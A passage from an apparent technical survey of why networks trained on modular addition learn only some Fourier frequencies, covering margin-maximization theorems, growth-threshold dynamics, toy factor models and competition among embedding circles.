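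The growth curve doesn't isolate the effect of the modulus, because the training settings also varied so that training would work at every size. In the plain networks, weight decay fell from 0.005 for the smallest moduli to 0.0000005 for the largest, and weight decay may itself affect the number of modes.

### The largest margin uses every frequency

If training only made the margin as large as possible, it would not stop at a logarithmic number of modes. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and no embedding. The inputs are one-hot (lists with a single 1), and every neuron has its own weight for each input number. A neuron adds its weight for a to its weight for b, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by its output weights.

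Scaling up all the weights would increase any margin, so the theorem fixes their total size, measured by the L₂,₃ norm. This norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed Euclidean lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. In every network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin over all p² pairs, each active neuron carries a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 has at least one neuron.

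The proof begins with an easier quantity, in which the average of the wrong scores replaces the highest one. This average margin is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so Morwani and colleagues can optimise one neuron at a time. In Fourier terms, a neuron contributes

2/((p − 1)p²) · Σ û(j)·v̂(j)·ŵ(−j), summed over all j ≠ 0,

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of its weights from a, from b and to the answers. Each term multiplies three coefficients of the same frequency. For a fixed total size, the sum is therefore largest when the neuron puts all its weight into one frequency, with an output phase equal to the sum of the two input phases. No frequency is better than another at this stage.

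Morwani and colleagues then combine such neurons, eight for each frequency, into a network in which every pair has the same margin and all the wrong answers get the same score. The average wrong score therefore equals the highest one, so the network that maximizes the easier quantity also maximizes the true margin. Any other network with the largest margin must also score the wrong answers equally, which again requires every frequency.

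Under the L₂,₃ norm, a network can split a given output among many neurons without increasing the norm, because doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and the cube of its length by eight. The limit on size therefore becomes a limit on total strength, as in the calculation for p = 59. Under the ordinary norm, which weight decay shrinks, doubling the weights multiplies the square of the length by only four, so one large neuron has a smaller norm than several small ones with the same total output. Morwani and colleagues chose their norm because others don't let neurons be combined as freely.

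The theorem describes the best possible network. An earlier result on margins links this network to the lowest point of the loss as the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero, but gradient descent may not reach that point. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, though, a network of 500 neurons trained on addition modulo 71 with a small L₂,₃ penalty came close to the predicted margin, and its neurons were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies.

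They also found a nearly even spread in a network of ReLU neurons, which set negative values to zero, trained with the ordinary squared penalty. These neurons were slightly less pure, with about 90% of each neuron's power in one frequency. So networks can learn every frequency under the ordinary penalty, even though the theorem doesn't cover it.

In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to sums of k numbers. They proved that a network with the largest margin still uses every frequency if its neurons raise their input to the k-th power and the norm changes to match. Their proof requires four times as many neurons for each additional number, reaching 2,944 for sums of four numbers modulo 47.

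For groups other than modular addition, using every mode isn't always best. Morwani and colleagues show that a network with the largest margin uses every non-trivial representation for permutations of up to five objects, but in general it may use only some of them.

The width condition also matters. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network with one neuron, far fewer than 4(p − 1), in which training does not lead to a single frequency.

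### What a network with every frequency computes

He and colleagues derived the scores of a network that uses all frequencies evenly, a condition they call full diversification. Every frequency has the same number of neurons, N, all neurons have the same overall scale, a, and the phases within each frequency balance out. If the neurons square their inputs, the score of answer j for the pair (x, y) is

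(aN/2) · (−1 + (p/2)·1{j = x+y} + (p/4)·1{j = 2x} + (p/4)·1{j = 2y}),

where 1{...} is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 9 + 7 with p = 13, the correct answer, 3, scores 5.5 in units of aN/2. The answers 5 and 1 score 2.25 each, and the other ten all score −1.

The two smaller peaks are at 9 + 9 = 5 and 7 + 7 = 1. They appear because this network applies the same weights to both inputs, which multiplies its scores by a factor that depends on x − y, much like the Pizza's factor. Morwani and colleagues' networks have separate weights for the two inputs, so the phases can vary independently and the extra peaks cancel. Even with the extra peaks, the correct answer leads by aNp/8, so a large enough scale makes its probability as close to 1 as desired.

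The formula assumes full diversification, and the evidence that training produces it is experimental. He and colleagues' modulo-23 network learned all 11 frequencies, and its neurons had similar scales.

He and colleagues also built networks by formula, without training, to measure how much each extra frequency helps. Each network had 128 neurons of fixed scale, and only the number of frequencies the neurons shared varied.

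| Frequencies | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Each added frequency lowers the loss, so leaving one out doesn't help a network with this kind of fixed budget. But four frequencies already reduce the loss to a small value, and adding more makes correct answers more certain.

Wide networks might end up with every frequency for a simpler reason than the margin. Their neurons develop separately early in training, so having many neurons could be enough to cover every frequency by chance. If each of 512 neurons settled on one of 11 frequencies at random, the chance that any frequency would be missing would be less than one in a billion billion. For 500 neurons and 35 frequencies, it would still be below one in 50,000.

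*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that in two-layer networks trained on all pairs in a generalised form of modular addition, each frequency ended up with a nearly equal share of the neurons. Such random choices would also produce this even spread, so finding every frequency in a network is not enough to show that training maximised its margin. Morwani and colleagues' direct measurement of the margin is better evidence.

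### Embeddings and depth

The two theoretical results are compatible, since a few frequencies give a workable margin and using all of them gives the largest one. But the trained networks do differ.

| Network | Trained by | Modulus | Frequencies available | Frequencies used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden layer, one-hot inputs | He and colleagues | 23 | 11 | 11 |
| One hidden layer, one-hot inputs | Morwani and colleagues | 71 | 35 | 35 |
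| Transformer with trainable embedding | Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 56 | 5 |
| Transformer with trainable embedding | Zhong and colleagues | 59 | 29 | 3 |

The number of neurons doesn't explain the difference. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had 512, more than the 448 that Morwani and colleagues' theorem requires for p = 113.

McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduced the number of frequencies a network learned. They trained plain networks on moduli from 59 to 66, all with 1,024 neurons per layer and the same learning rate, weight decay and share of training pairs. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned every possible frequency, about half as many as the modulus. The researchers conclude that the embedding is why earlier studies of networks with one hidden layer had found only three to seven frequencies.

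Adding further layers reduced the count slightly more, across almost all combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In networks for addition modulo 91, widening the hidden layer from 128 to about 8,200 neurons also lowered the count. If the networks were short of neurons, one would expect widening to raise it, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't fully understand the result.

A network with one-hot inputs can rely on only some of the available frequencies. Sager and colleagues studied networks for addition modulo 31 in which each neuron has its own weight for every input number. They removed frequencies from the first-layer weights, measured accuracy on held-out pairs, and found that the networks relied on a small set of frequencies. A different learning rule spread this reliance over more frequencies. The number of frequencies a network relies on therefore depends on how it is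 trained as well as on its architecture.

The embedding's effect is especially puzzling because the embedding doesn't limit what these networks can compute. McCracken and colleagues' embeddings had 128 coordinates, more than any modulus in the comparison, and the embedding is only multiplied by weights before it reaches the neurons. Multiplying the two sets of weights together gives an equivalent network with one-hot inputs, and the weights of any network with one-hot inputs can be split back into two such sets. The solution with every frequency is therefore still available, but training finds a different one. The cause must be the path training takes or how weight decay acts on two sets of weights instead of one. One possible explanation is that modes compete for room in the embedding.

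McCracken and colleagues found that their deeper networks had lower losses and larger margins than the shallow ones despite using fewer frequencies. Some neurons in the later layers repeat the first layer's computation. They conjecture that this repetition raises the correct answer's score much more than the wrong ones', much like an error-correcting code. If so, each frequency adds more margin in a deep network, so fewer are enough. This would not explain why training stops adding frequencies when more would still lower the loss.

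McCracken and colleagues showed by experiment that an embedding or extra depth causes the drop, but wrote that they did not know why. Nobody had proved an explanation when they published these results in May 2025. Their calculation shows only that a logarithmic number of frequencies gives a good margin, and Morwani and colleagues' theorem does not cover embeddings or a second hidden layer.

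## Why a mode grows to full strength or dies out

Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, so any frequency nearly absent from a trained network must have shrunk during training or fallen far behind the others. Wang and colleagues' equations for early training show how two frequencies that start at almost the same size can end up at very different sizes.

### A threshold for growth

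In those equations, a neuron has three components for each frequency, one in each set of weights (from a, from b and to the answers). Each component grows in proportion to the product of the other two and decays at rate λ. Growth depends on this product because the neuron's contribution to the scores depends on all three components, so increasing one barely changes the loss while the other two are near zero.

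Suppose that the three components have the same size x, and that the phase of the output weights equals the sum of the two input phases. The three equations then reduce to one:

dx/dt = Cx² − λx.

C is a positive constant that depends on the training data and the shape of the neurons' response. The growth term is proportional to x² and the decay term to x, so decay is larger when x is below λ/C and growth is larger when x is above it.

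With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, the balance point is 0.1. The table shows one component that starts just below it and one that starts just above.

| Time | Start of 0.09 | Start of 0.11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.133 |
| 20 | 0.055 | 0.305 |
| 23 | 0.047 | 1.07 |

The second component takes 20 units of time to triple and only 3 more to triple again. According to the equation, it becomes infinite at t = 10·log 11, or about 24. The first component shrinks to 0.006 by t = 50.

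Wang and colleagues express the condition for survival as a time limit. Without weight decay, any component with starting size x₀ would diverge at time 1/(Cx₀). With weight decay, it diverges only if this time is shorter than 1/λ. In the example, the limit is 10. Without decay, components starting at 0.11 and 0.09 would diverge at times 9.1 and 11.1, so with decay the first still diverges and the second dies out.

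Real components start with unequal sizes and mismatched phases, but both differences fade as a component grows. The push on each component is proportional to cos δ, where δ is the phase mismatch, so the components shrink while δ exceeds 90°. Wang and colleagues prove that δ moves towards zero from almost any start. The sizes even out because the push adds the same amount to the square of each size, while decay shrinks the gaps between the squares. The exact threshold therefore depends on all three starting sizes and on the phases, but each frequency still either grows to full strength or dies out.

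Their main experiment is consistent with this explanation. In a 2,000-neuron network trained on addition modulo 113, weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero, while the few that grew were close to pure waves. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose at the same time. The experiment didn't measure the threshold.

In practice, the weights stay finite. The equation applies when the weights are small enough that the network gives all p answers nearly equal probability. As the scores grow, the correct answer's probability rises, and training pushes it up less strongly. Terms omitted from the derivation also start to matter. Wang and colleagues say only that the approximation fails above some size, where they expect weight decay to stop the growth. So the equation explains which components grow and how suddenly, but not how strong they become.

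The threshold also applies to one frequency in one neuron, whereas a mode usually involves a group of neurons. A frequency can die out in most neurons and still become a mode if it grows in a few. This is likely in a wide network unless the frequencies also compete with one another.

### Two factors and three

Toy models with squared error can follow a mode to its final strength, because squared error gives it a fixed target. In the simplest one, the strength of the mode is the product of two weights, a and b, and the target is s. With weight decay as a penalty, the loss is

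½(s − ab)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

For a given product, the penalty is lowest when the two weights are equal, where it is λ times the product. The best product is therefore s − λ, or zero if λ is larger than s. With s = 1, the mode settles at 0.7 if λ = 0.3 and at 0.1 if λ = 0.9. So as weight decay increases, a mode with two factors weakens smoothly from its target to zero.

A third factor changes this. If three equal weights of size x multiply to give the strength and the target is 1, the loss is

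½(1 − x³)² + 1.5λx².

Close to zero, x³ is much smaller than x², so a small increase in x raises the penalty more than it improves accuracy. Zero is therefore a local minimum, a point from which every small step increases the loss, no matter how weak the decay. A second minimum exists away from zero when λ is below about 0.472, but its loss is lower than the loss at zero only up to λ = 0.397. The table gives the strength with the lowest loss.

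| λ | Two factors | Three factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 |

With three factors, the best strength falls gradually to 0.5 as λ increases and then drops straight to zero, so a strength such as 0.3 is never the best choice.

Both toy models are special cases of a result in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026). The paper studies linear networks, whose neurons only add up their weighted inputs, so the whole network is equivalent to the product of its layers' weights, with one factor per layer. For n factors, the paper's formulas imply that the best strength just before the drop is (n − 2)/(n − 1) of the target. This is a half for three factors and three quarters for five. For two factors it is zero, so there is no sudden drop.

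The three-factor model also supplies what the growth equation lacked. Under gradient descent, each weight follows

dx/dt = x²(1 − x³) − λx,

which is the earlier equation with C = 1 and an extra factor that stops the growth as the mode approaches its target. With λ = 0.1, a start of 0.09 still dies out. A start of 0.11 gets halfway to its final strength by about t = 23 and then levels off at a strength of 0.90. The loss there is 0.145, compared with 0.5 at zero. A mode can therefore die out even when learning it would greatly reduce the loss.

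A two-factor mode can't die out just because its weights start too small. Its weights follow dx/dt = x(s − λ − x²), where s is the strength of the target and λ is the decay. If s is larger than λ, small positive weights grow by a nearly constant percentage per unit of time. In a three-factor mode, the percentage growth rate of small weights increases with their size and is negative below the threshold, so whether the mode grows or dies out depends on its starting size as well as on the target and the decay.

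Whether a mode survives can also depend on how the weight decay λ has changed over time. If λ rises slowly, a network that already has the three-factor mode keeps it until λ reaches 0.472, where the second minimum disappears, even though a mode strength of zero has had the lower loss since λ passed 0.397. If λ then falls again, the mode stays at zero. Ladewig and colleagues note that random noise in training can push a network out of such a minimum, but only rarely, because the loss has to rise first.

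Earlier work had shown that linear networks with two factors, meaning one hidden layer, behave differently from those with more. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, proved that with weight decay and two or more hidden layers, setting all weights to zero is always a local minimum. With one hidden layer, zero traps training only if it is also the best solution. They add that common initialization methods can start a deep network where training leads to zero. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved that as weight decay increases, a linear network with one hidden layer gradually loses what it has learned, while one with more hidden layers loses it in a jump. They found the same difference in experiments with nonlinear networks.

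For modular addition, a network with one hidden layer multiplies three weights together, so counting hidden layers would be misleading. The neurons' nonlinear response multiplies the weight from a by the weight from b, and the output weight is the third factor. If the neurons square their input, for instance, and these weights are u, v and w, then (u + v)²·w contains the term 2uvw, which is the only term that combines the two numbers.

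The toy models are only illustrations. They represent a mode as two or three weights with a fixed target, whereas a real mode is spread over many neurons and cross-entropy doesn't give it a fixed target. But they show that weight decay alone doesn't make learning all-or-nothing, and that whether it is depends on how many factors are multiplied together.

### Learning modes one after another

Even two factors can make learning look all-or-nothing for a while. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked this out for linear networks without weight decay. They described the training data by the correlations between inputs and outputs, and split these into independent patterns, each with its own strength s. These patterns are the modes of their theory. In a network with one hidden layer and suitable starting weights, the modes don't affect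 each other, and the learned strength u of each one follows

τ·du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a constant that sets the unit of time. Growth is slow at first because u is small and slow at the end because s − u is small, so the curve is S-shaped.

The time it takes to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is the mode's strength. With τ = 1 and a starting value of u = 0.001, a mode of strength 1 is half learned at t = 3.5, one of strength 0.5 at t = 6.2 and one of strength 0.25 at t = 11. The strongest takes only 2.2 units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength. A smaller starting value delays this rise but doesn't change how long it takes. Midway through training, some modes are almost fully learned while others have barely grown.

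Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on a task with 32 input patterns, each paired with a list of 1,000 features generated by a branching tree. The predicted curves matched those of a simulated linear network reasonably well when it started from small random weights. They also matched those of a nonlinear network on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues warn that the nonlinear match probably depends on the problem.

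In this theory, a network that trains long enough learns every mode, unless its hidden layer is too narrow to hold them all, in which case it learns only the strongest. The theory also relies on differences in strength to explain why the network learns modes at different times, but in ordinary modular addition all frequencies are equally strong.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a network that learns addition modulo 20 from inputs whose frequencies have unequal strengths. The network has one hidden layer with squared responses. Each number is a shifted copy of one fixed pattern, built from three waves of frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the frequencies one at a time, strongest first.

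When modes have equal strengths, only differences in their starting weights can separate them in time, and these differences matter much more with three factors than with two. In Saxe and colleagues' two-factor equation with s = 1, doubling the starting weights makes a mode rise only about 0.7 time units earlier, which is less than a third of the time the rise takes. With three factors and no decay, doubling them halves the time until the mode diverges. If C = 1, a component that starts at 0.02 diverges at t = 50, when one that started at 0.01 has reached only 0.02. A modest early lead can therefore become very large even before weight decay removes anything.

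### A phase transition at equilibrium

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), which Vaintrob cited as *Droplets of good representations*, reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the network at equilibrium instead of following the path of training. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel add random noise to gradient descent with weight decay and let the network run until it reaches equilibrium, where the weights still fluctuate but their statistics no longer change. The probability of finding a neuron with particular weights is then proportional to e^(−S), where S is a quantity they can calculate, so the most likely weights are those with the lowest S.

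For modular addition, they use a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, and they measure squared error over all p² pairs. S then splits into a separate part for each frequency. If a neuron has an amount r of the frequency in each of its two sets of input weights, weight decay adds a term proportional to r² to S, and the neuron's usefulness subtracts a term proportional to r⁴. The second power is four rather than three because they average over the output weights. As in the three-factor model, the r² term is larger near r = 0, so r = 0 is always a local minimum of S.

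At large r, the benefit would outgrow the cost without limit. Rubin and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty on the sixth power of the Fourier components, which creates a second minimum far from zero. They chose this form partly because it keeps the frequencies separate. A more natural penalty, on the sixth power of the weights themselves, gave similar results in an approximate calculation.

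As the noise decreases, the second minimum sinks until it is as deep as the one at zero. Some neurons then jump to it while the rest stay near zero. This is a first-order phase transition, as when steam condenses by forming droplets instead of gradually thickening throughout. Each neuron that jumps reduces the network's remaining error, which makes the next jump less beneficial. This feedback keeps the two minima equally deep over a range of noise levels. For p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the range runs from 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error falls by about 30% across it. Below that range, nearly all the neurons have moved away from zero.

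These figures come from solving the theory's equations on a computer. Rubin and colleagues didn't train networks on modular addition, though they point out that their predicted weights agree with the waves Andrey Gromov had found in earlier experiments. They tested the theory on another task, training 200 networks of different sizes, with added noise, to learn a cubic function of one direction in the input. The distribution of the neurons' weights agreed well with the prediction, and the transition was sharper in larger networks. The cubic part started to appear at about the predicted noise level.

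The modular addition result is exact only in a limit where the number of neurons grows as the fourth power of p. It describes equilibrium rather than the course of training, and it assumes training on every pair, so it doesn't cover held-out pairs. The most important limitation for the number of modes is that all frequencies are equivalent in the theory, so the network as a whole contains equal amounts of each. Rubin and colleagues therefore explain why a neuron has either a lot of a frequency or almost none, but not why a network would end up with five frequencies out of 56.

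### Do modes have to compete?

In the dialogue with Hänni, Vaintrob's explanation was that circuits conflict, and their pushes mostly cancel until one circuit gets ahead by chance. Vaintrob called this symmetry breaking because no circuit has an advantage until then.

Vaintrob was the first to notice a problem with applying the argument to memorisation. When there are many possible answers, raising one correct score hardly changes the total over all answers at the start of training. Cross-entropy therefore pushes up the correct scores of all the training examples about equally, and the examples don't compete. Squared error seemed even worse for the argument because it pushes hardest on the scores furthest from their targets, which is the opposite of a slow start followed by faster growth.

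Hänni showed that the problem doesn't depend on the loss. Suppose the best direction for each of m training examples is a random vector in the space of all N weights. Gradient descent moves along the sum of these vectors. Each example gains from its own vector, while the other vectors add random noise that is typically √(m/N) times that gain. With four times as many weights as examples, the noise is typically half the gain, so a small step improves about 98% of the examples. With a hundred times as many weights as examples, it improves practically all of them. Memorised examples can all grow at once, so it remains to explain why modes can't.

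Modes grow unevenly even in networks where all of them fit, so a lack of room in the embedding can't be the whole explanation. The growth equation suggests a better one, that small modes grow slowly because they are small. In Wang and colleagues' approximation, the frequencies in a neuron don't interact, yet some grow faster and faster while others fade. Squared error doesn't remove a small mode's disadvantage. In the three-factor equation, the factor (1 − x³) is largest when the mode is furthest from its target, but it multiplies x², which is then close to zero.

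Memorising an example probably doesn't involve this slow start. The network already has random weights in every layer, so adjusting one layer while the others stay fixed is enough to raise one score, and the example effectively has a single factor. A one-factor model follows dx/dt = s − x − λx, which is fastest at x = 0 and has no threshold. Vaintrob similarly argued in the dialogue that memorisation is faster because memorising an example effectively takes only one weight, while a generalising circuit takes many. This difference may also explain why the examples can all grow together.

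Hänni also asked how a generalising circuit begins. A tiny version might be present from the start and grow steadily, or the weights might wander at random until they happen to form a small version. For modular addition, Wang and colleagues' equations support the first possibility. Every frequency is present at the start, and the equations predicted most of the outcomes in the test modulo 7 without including any random wandering.

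Vaintrob's argument about regularisation required a mode's benefit to grow faster than its share of the weight budget, which here is the sum of the squared weights. Whether it does depends on how many factors are multiplied together to give the mode's strength. With two factors of equal size x, the strength and the budget used are both proportional to x², so five modes and fifty modes have the same total strength for the same budget. With three, the strength is proportional to x³ but the budget used is still proportional to x², so fifty equal modes have less than a third of the total strength of five for the same budget. This removes the circularity that Vaintrob admitted to, at least for single-neuron modes.

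The calculation is less convincing for modes that consist of many neurons. If 100 neurons of equal size serve five modes, with 20 neurons each, reassigning them to fifty modes with two each changes neither the total strength nor the budget, so weight decay favours fewer active neurons but not fewer modes. An embedding might change this, because all neurons of one frequency then take their input from the same circle in the embedding. The whole mode shares that circle's weights as factors, so if the circle is small, every neuron in the mode gets little push to grow. This could partly explain why the embedding reduced the number of modes so sharply in McCracken and colleagues' networks.

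## Which modes win, and what they compete for

Frequencies compete at two levels. Inside a single neuron, the frequencies in the starting weights grow at different speeds until one dominates, which explains why most neurons end up with one frequency each. This competition does not limit how many frequencies the whole network has, because different neurons can end up with different ones. Across the network, some frequencies keep growing while others disappear from every neuron.

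### The race inside a neuron

He et al. call the contest inside a neuron a lottery, because the random starting weights decide the winner. In their networks, a neuron applies the same weights to both inputs. At frequency k, these weights form a wave with magnitude α and phase φ, so the inputs x and y contribute α·cos(2πkx/p + φ) and α·cos(2πky/p + φ). The neuron's output weights form another wave, with magnitude β and phase ψ.

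If the neuron squares the sum of its inputs, the result includes the product of the two cosines, which contains a wave in x + y with phase 2φ. The output wave's phase, ψ, should therefore also be 2φ. Averaged over all pairs, the neuron changes the correct answer's score by an amount proportional to α²β·cos D, where D = 2φ − ψ is the phase misalignment. For given α and β, the neuron raises the score most when D is 0. It has no average effect at 90° and lowers the score at 180°.

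While the weights are small, gradient descent simply increases this amount, which gives

dα/dt = 2p·αβ·cos D,

dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D,

dD/dt = −p·(4β + α²/β)·sin D.

As in Wang and colleagues' equations, each frequency develops independently and D moves towards zero. D moves faster when the magnitudes are larger, so alignment and growth speed each other up.

Suppose three frequencies in one neuron start with all magnitudes equal to κ and misalignments of 30°, 90° and 150°. According to the equations, the first reaches infinite magnitude at time 0.64, measured in units of 1/(pκ). By then the output magnitude of the second has only quadrupled. The third shrank while its phase turned and has just returned to about its starting size.

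He et al. prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size with random phases, the one with the smallest misalignment wins. It outgrows all the others by any chosen factor in a time of order log p/(pκ), with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. The proof applies to a network with one hidden layer, squared responses and one-hot inputs, trained on all pairs from very small weights. It ignores the small errors in the equations above.

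Assuming equal sizes makes it easy to miss how weak the effect of phase can be. With 11 frequencies, the smallest misalignment is 15° on average and the second smallest is 30°. Two frequencies with these misalignments grow at almost the same rate, so the better-aligned one has to grow about 500-fold before it is ten times as large as the other. If the weights start at 0.02, as in some of He and colleagues' simulations, they would be around 10 by then, and the equations would no longer hold.

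Ordinary random weights also give the frequencies different starting sizes, which can matter more than the phases. A frequency that starts 10% larger becomes infinite about 9% sooner, while reducing its misalignment from 30° to 15° shortens the time by only 1.4%. But a frequency that starts with a misalignment of 150° takes about twice as long as one that starts at 30°. In simulations by He and colleagues, a large starting size and a small misalignment both helped too. In one neuron they tracked, frequency 7 started with the smallest misalignment of the 11 frequencies and pulled away from the others after about 1,000 steps.

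These networks were trained without weight decay, so a neuron can specialise in one frequency even if nothing removes the others. The other frequencies stay small while the winning one grows. In ReLU neurons, weak waves also appear at multiples of the winning frequency. In the input weights, the wave at three times the winning frequency is about a ninth as strong as the wave at the winning frequency itself.

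This race doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer kept only five frequencies, because the misalignments are independent across neurons. If each of its 512 neurons had picked a frequency at random, there would have been a more than 99% chance of all 56 possible frequencies appearing.

Neurons can also limit each other's growth. He et al. found that networks with squared activations often train badly, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow so fast that they dominate the output and the others never grow enough. A frequency can therefore win inside its neuron and still contribute little to the network's output. ReLU networks did not have this problem.

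### Survival in a shared embedding

With a trainable embedding, all neurons of one frequency depend on the same circle, so a frequency can win or lose across the whole network at once.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tracked these circles in networks for addition modulo 59. The networks had an embedding of width 128 and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They trained them on 80% of the pairs for 30,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.5. They measured each circle's strength by its signal, the squared size of the embedding's Fourier component at that frequency. All 29 frequencies started with roughly similar signals, but only three to five survived, and the signals of the rest fell almost to zero.

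To measure how much the starting embedding matters, researchers trained 50 networks from each of ten starting embeddings. Each network had new starting weights in the other layers and a new selection of training pairs. For each embedding, they counted how often each frequency survived. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85. This correlation uses averages over many runs, and in any single run the frequencies with the strongest initial signals did not always survive.

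A perturbation test gives stronger evidence that a frequency's initial signal affects whether it survives. Ding and colleagues took a random starting embedding, enlarged or shrank the circle of one arbitrary frequency, and trained the network as usual. The frequency survived in nearly every run if its initial signal was far above the average of the others, and rarely if it was far below.

They also built embeddings in which only two frequencies had a substantial signal and all the others had a signal of 10⁻⁶. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker one survived more often when its signal was closer to the stronger one's. But sometimes a frequency with almost no initial signal grew and became part of the solution, which shouldn't happen if each frequency's growth depends only on its own size. One possible cause is that training left out a fifth of the pairs. He and colleagues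 point out that frequencies develop separately only when training covers all pairs, so an incomplete training set lets one frequency affect another.

In the ordinary runs, the initial differences were small, since signals typically differ from their average by about 9% with random Gaussian weights and an embedding width of 128. Training must amplify these differences greatly to separate the survivors from the rest. Most of this amplification happens early, because the push on the embedding from the training examples peaks around step 100 and is close to zero after step 1,000. After that, weight decay is the main influence on the circles.

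How a signal changes early in training also helps predict whether it survives. Ding and colleagues measured how much each signal changed in the first few steps. All signals shrank because of weight decay, but those that shrank less were more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used the initial signal and this early change was right 83.8% of the time. This is much weaker evidence than the perturbation test. If the classifier was tested on all 29 frequencies, always predicting that a frequency dies would have been right between 83% and 90% of the time.

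### Room for circles

The circles might be competing for space in the embedding. Each circle takes up two dimensions, so the number of separate circles can be at most half the embedding's width. More can fit if their planes overlap, but then a neuron that reads one circle also picks up part of another.

Ding and colleagues compared embedding widths from 16 to 128 with p = 59 and found that networks with wider embeddings kept more frequencies. They describe width as a resource that the circles compete for, as species compete for food. A width of 16 has room for only eight circles, so lack of space could limit how many survive. A width of 128 has room for 64, more than twice the number of frequencies that exist, but only three to five survived.

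The same gap appears in the run where Vaintrob and Rimsky saw five modes, although twelve would fit. They preferred narrow embeddings, which made the networks more efficient, and combined them with hidden layers large enough to memorise the training examples.

Two more examples come from 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a published set of training runs for one-layer transformers. Both models had an embedding width of 128 and were trained with a weight decay of 1.0. One learned addition modulo 53 with frequencies 2, 9, 20 and 25, and the other learned addition modulo 113 with frequencies 21, 26, 34 and 44. In each model, the four frequencies accounted for more than 90% of the embedding's variance.

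| Networks | Modulus | Circles that fit | Frequencies available | Frequencies kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaintrob and Rimsky | not reported | 12 | not reported | 5 |
| Ding and colleagues | 59 | 64 | 29 | 3 to 5 |
| 575-lab | 53 | 64 | 26 | 4 |
| 575-lab | 113 | 64 | 56 | 4 |
| Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 64 | 56 | 5 |

Width can affect the number of survivors even when there is enough room. Initial signals typically differ by about 25% at a width of 16 and 9% at 128, so the frequencies start more nearly equal in a wide embedding. This could let more of them grow together before any gets far ahead. The initial circles are also rounder in wider embeddings. Ding and colleagues tested whether rounder circles are more likely to survive, but the results were inconclusive.

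They also froze the embedding vectors at their random starting values and trained only the later layers. Held-out loss was sharply lower when the embedding was wider than 59, the modulus. At such widths, the 59 random vectors are linearly independent, so the next layer can extract a perfect circle of any frequency from them, given suitable weights. A wide random embedding therefore contains all 29 circles before training starts. When the embedding is trainable, training keeps a few of these circles and shrinks the others, although the later layers could have used them all.

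### Competing for the remaining error

If the circles have enough room, they must be competing for something else. The cross-entropy loss suggests an answer. Suppose that the score of every answer is a sum of cosines, one for each mode, multiplied by that mode's strength. The slope of the loss then determines how hard training pushes each mode to grow:

push on mode k = 1 − average of cos(2πk(j − c)/p).

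Here c is the correct answer, and the average runs over all answers j, weighted by the network's current probabilities. At the start the network gives all answers about the same probability, so the average is about zero and the push is about 1 for every frequency. When the network gives the correct answer nearly all the probability, the average is close to 1 and the push on every mode is close to zero. Each mode that improves the predictions therefore leaves less error for the others to correct.

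The push also depends on which wrong answers remain likely. In the earlier network with frequencies 3, 15 and 17 for addition modulo 59, the highest-scoring wrong answer is 20 away from the correct one. If the network gave each of these two answers probability one half, the push would be 0.46 on frequency 17, 0.07 on frequency 15 and 0.003 on frequency 3. Frequency 3 barely separates the two answers, so strengthening it would hardly lower the loss.

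Two modes compete if strengthening one reduces the push on the other. Under this formula, that happens when answers that score high at one frequency also tend to score high at the other, with each answer weighted by its probability. If high scores at one frequency tend to go with low scores at the other, the modes help each other, because strengthening one makes the other more useful. At the start, the scores at different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the modes don't interact. Once the correct answer has nearly all the probability, every pair competes, because the correct answer has the highest score at every frequency, so modes can help each other only between these two stages.

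In the growth equation for a single neuron, a component grows only if its size is above λ/C, where λ is the strength of weight decay and C measures the push from training. As the error shrinks, C falls but λ stays the same, so the threshold rises and a component that was growing can start to shrink. Larger components stay above the threshold for longer, which favours the modes that are already larger.

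575-lab's run modulo 113 contains a likely example. Frequency 25 grew to 7% of the embedding's variance by epoch 12,000 (an epoch here is one training step on all the training pairs), compared with the 1.8% it would have if all 56 frequencies had equal shares. Frequency 25 then shrank until it was no longer among the significant frequencies. A falling push can explain why a mode would grow this much and then disappear, which a fixed threshold can't easily explain.

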